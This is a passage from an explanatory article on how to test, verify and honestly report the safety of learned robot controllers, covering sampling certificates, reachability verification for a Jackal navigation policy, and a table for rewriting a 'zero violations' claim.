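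Curcio and colleagues do not report how many scenarios they sampled, but with ε and δ both at 1%, a test without violations needs at least 459. They drew the starting states uniformly from the region being tested. For the quadrotor, the initial region makes up 0.45% of the enlarged one, so only about two of 459 starting states would fall inside it. Because 0.45% is below the 1% limit, the certificate for the enlarged region would allow the network to fail from every start in the initial region. Curcio and colleagues also tested the initial region separately and found no violations there.

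Repeated testing is a more serious concern, because every failed test leads to more training and a new test, and Curcio and colleagues describe no correction for the number of attempts. If 50 successive networks were all just above the 1% limit, the chance that at least one would pass is about 40%.

The physical experiments showed the limits of both kinds of evidence. The proof for the linear controller's region assumed no wind, and the controller failed when a powerful fan blew on the real quadrotor. A network trained with noise in its observations and actions followed the course with the smallest tracking error.

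Networks from the first stage of the curriculum also failed, although they had passed the sampling test on the initial region. One could not stabilise Cartpole, and neither of the two quadrotor versions completed its course in the more detailed Gazebo simulator. They may have failed because the dynamics changed or because the task took them outside their verified region. Curcio and colleagues conclude that transfer to hardware requires a larger verified region. Their results fit that conclusion, but the final networks had also trained for longer and on harder cases, and the comparison covers only two systems.

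### Checking what a network might do

Reachability verification replaces some of the sampling with a proof about the network. He and colleagues applied it to the navigation policy they later ran on a physical Jackal robot. The policy takes distances to obstacles as input and outputs a speed and a turning rate. The verifier computes which commands the policy could give if every input were wrong by up to 0.01.

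There are infinitely many possible wrong inputs, so the verifier handles them all at once. It describes them by a polynomial plus an interval that contains the approximation error, and carries both through the network layer by layer. Where no simple polynomial can match a layer exactly, the verifier uses an approximation and widens the interval to cover the difference. The resulting range is certain to contain every command the policy could give. In simulation these ranges were narrow, at 0.019 metres per second for speed and 0.087 radians per second for turning.

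He and colleagues then take the lowest, middle and highest value of each command, which makes nine combinations, and simulate the robot's movement under each combination for one control interval. The state passes if the robot stays more than 0.4 metres from every obstacle in all nine simulations.

The proof covers only the range of commands. He and colleagues describe the collision check as a sampled test and say that it does not prove the safety of the whole system. The check ignores commands between the nine it samples, but this gap is small because the ranges are narrow. The short horizon leaves a larger gap, because a robot driving straight at a wall can pass at every step until it is one control interval from a collision. This helps explain why most states in the trials that ended in collisions passed the check.

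The resulting safety rate can also rank policies in the wrong order. RCPO, an algorithm that limits the average cost, collided in 4% of simulated trials and TD3 collided in 15%, but RCPO had the lower safety rate, at 97.4%. The check measures how sensitive the policy is to small sensor errors in the states it visited, so a customer also needs the collision rate.

The method also requires a lot of computation. It took 2.5 seconds per state on ten processor threads, and He and colleagues kept the network's layers to 26 units each so that the verifier could handle them.

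### Whether to trust the proof or the test

Those who favour proofs point out that a test can only sample the possible states and disturbances. A proof covers every state and disturbance within its assumptions, including combinations too rare to appear in any test of practical size. It also makes those assumptions explicit.

Those who favour tests reply that the danger lies in the assumptions. The proof for the quadrotor's linear controller did not help in the wind. A hardware test would have included friction, delays and worn parts even if no one had thought to model them. Curcio and colleagues describe a similar trade-off. Formal verification is rigorous, but whether engineers can use it depends on the network and the system model. Conclusions from simulated tests depend on how well the sampled conditions represent real ones.

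Both objections are sound, and the failure of the first-stage networks shows that both can apply to the same simulator test. Such a test samples a limited number of cases from a model that may be wrong.

A team can combine a proof and a test by using the test to check the proof's assumptions. If a theorem rules out violations whenever its assumptions hold, then

p ≤ P(at least one assumption fails during the episode).

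Suppose a theorem guarantees that a drone will avoid obstacles as long as no gust exceeds 8 metres per second. A weather station can record gusts for months without any flights. If none of 2,995 independently chosen flight times had a stronger gust, we can say with 95% confidence that the chance of such a gust at a flight time is at most 0.1%. The same measurements would apply to every controller the theorem covers, whereas direct flight tests would have to be repeated for each one.

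This bound assumes that the wind at the station matches the wind at the drone and that the measurements are independent. Gusty periods cluster, so measurements from one calm week are far from independent. Wind measurements also don't test the theorem's other assumptions, including those about the drone's weight, sensors and controller software, all of which must hold.

Combining test results with a safety guarantee can give a looser bound than testing directly. Cloete and colleagues used a theorem to extend the bound for their base policy to modified policies. When the modified policy could make an action up to 25% more likely, the resulting bound on its violation probability was about 100%, even though episodes lasted at most 21 steps. Direct tests of 1,000 episodes gave a bound of about 2.5%.

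In most benchmark papers, no one has proved the policies safe under assumptions that were checked on the robot. The test results are then the only evidence of safety, and readers can judge them only if the researchers describe the test in full.

### Rewriting "our method achieves zero violations"

Kress-Gazit and colleagues published guidance on reporting robot evaluations. They ask researchers to define success in detail before the test, give the number of runs as well as percentages, and say when the runs took place. They also ask researchers to describe the starting conditions and how these relate to the training data, analyse the results statistically, and describe how the robot failed.

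They want a detailed definition because three of them disagreed about a run in which a robot poured ice into a sink, hesitated, and then tipped the cup over on the table. Two called the run a failure and the third called it a success. They recommend that the person who designed the behaviour write the definition and that somebody else judge the runs, because this exposes gaps in the wording. A precise definition can still leave out safety. In another of their examples, a robot had to place an energy bar on a tray, and collisions with other items did not count as failures, so its success rate of 14 in 20 is no evidence about collisions.

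The guidance is mainly about task success on physical robots, so a safety report also has to cover the training runs and how the policy was chosen. Suppose a team trains five navigation policies and runs each for 100 simulated episodes. Two of the policies touch a hazard. The team picks one of the other three, tests it again in simulation and on a robot, and writes "our method achieves zero violations". The table lists what the report should state instead.

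| Item | What to state | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | the exact condition and who or what judges it | any contact with a hazard, judged by the simulator or, on hardware, by an observer outside the design team |
| Episodes (n) | their number and length, and how many had a violation | 1,000 episodes of 50 seconds, none with a violation |
| Training seeds | the number of training runs and the result of each | five, of which two produced policies that touched a hazard |
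| Selection | how the team chose the policy, and on which episodes | no contact in 100 earlier episodes, which do not count towards n |
| Distribution | how the team drew the test conditions, and whether noise or a filter was active | new random layouts of the same type as in training, with no action noise and no filter |
| Bound | the method, the confidence level and the unit | Clopper-Pearson, one-sided 95%, at most 0.3% per episode |
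| Hardware trials | their number, dates and setting, and the result | 30 trials over three days in one room, none with contact |

The word "method" has to go first. The team's algorithm produced a policy that touched a hazard in two of five training runs, and with 95% confidence the true share could be as high as 81%. The clean record belongs to one policy. The claim that the data allow is:

> One policy, chosen from five training runs, touched no hazard in 1,000 new simulated 50-second episodes. With 95% confidence, its chance of touching one is at most 0.3% per episode for layouts drawn the same way. It also touched nothing in 30 trials on a physical robot in one room. If those trials were independent, the 95% upper bound for that room is 9.5% per trial. Two of the other four policies touched a hazard in earlier tests.

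Even a short abstract can include "one selected policy had no hazard contact in 1,000 simulated episodes (95% upper bound 0.3%) or 30 hardware trials (9.5%)". Readers need these numbers to decide whether 30 trials are enough.
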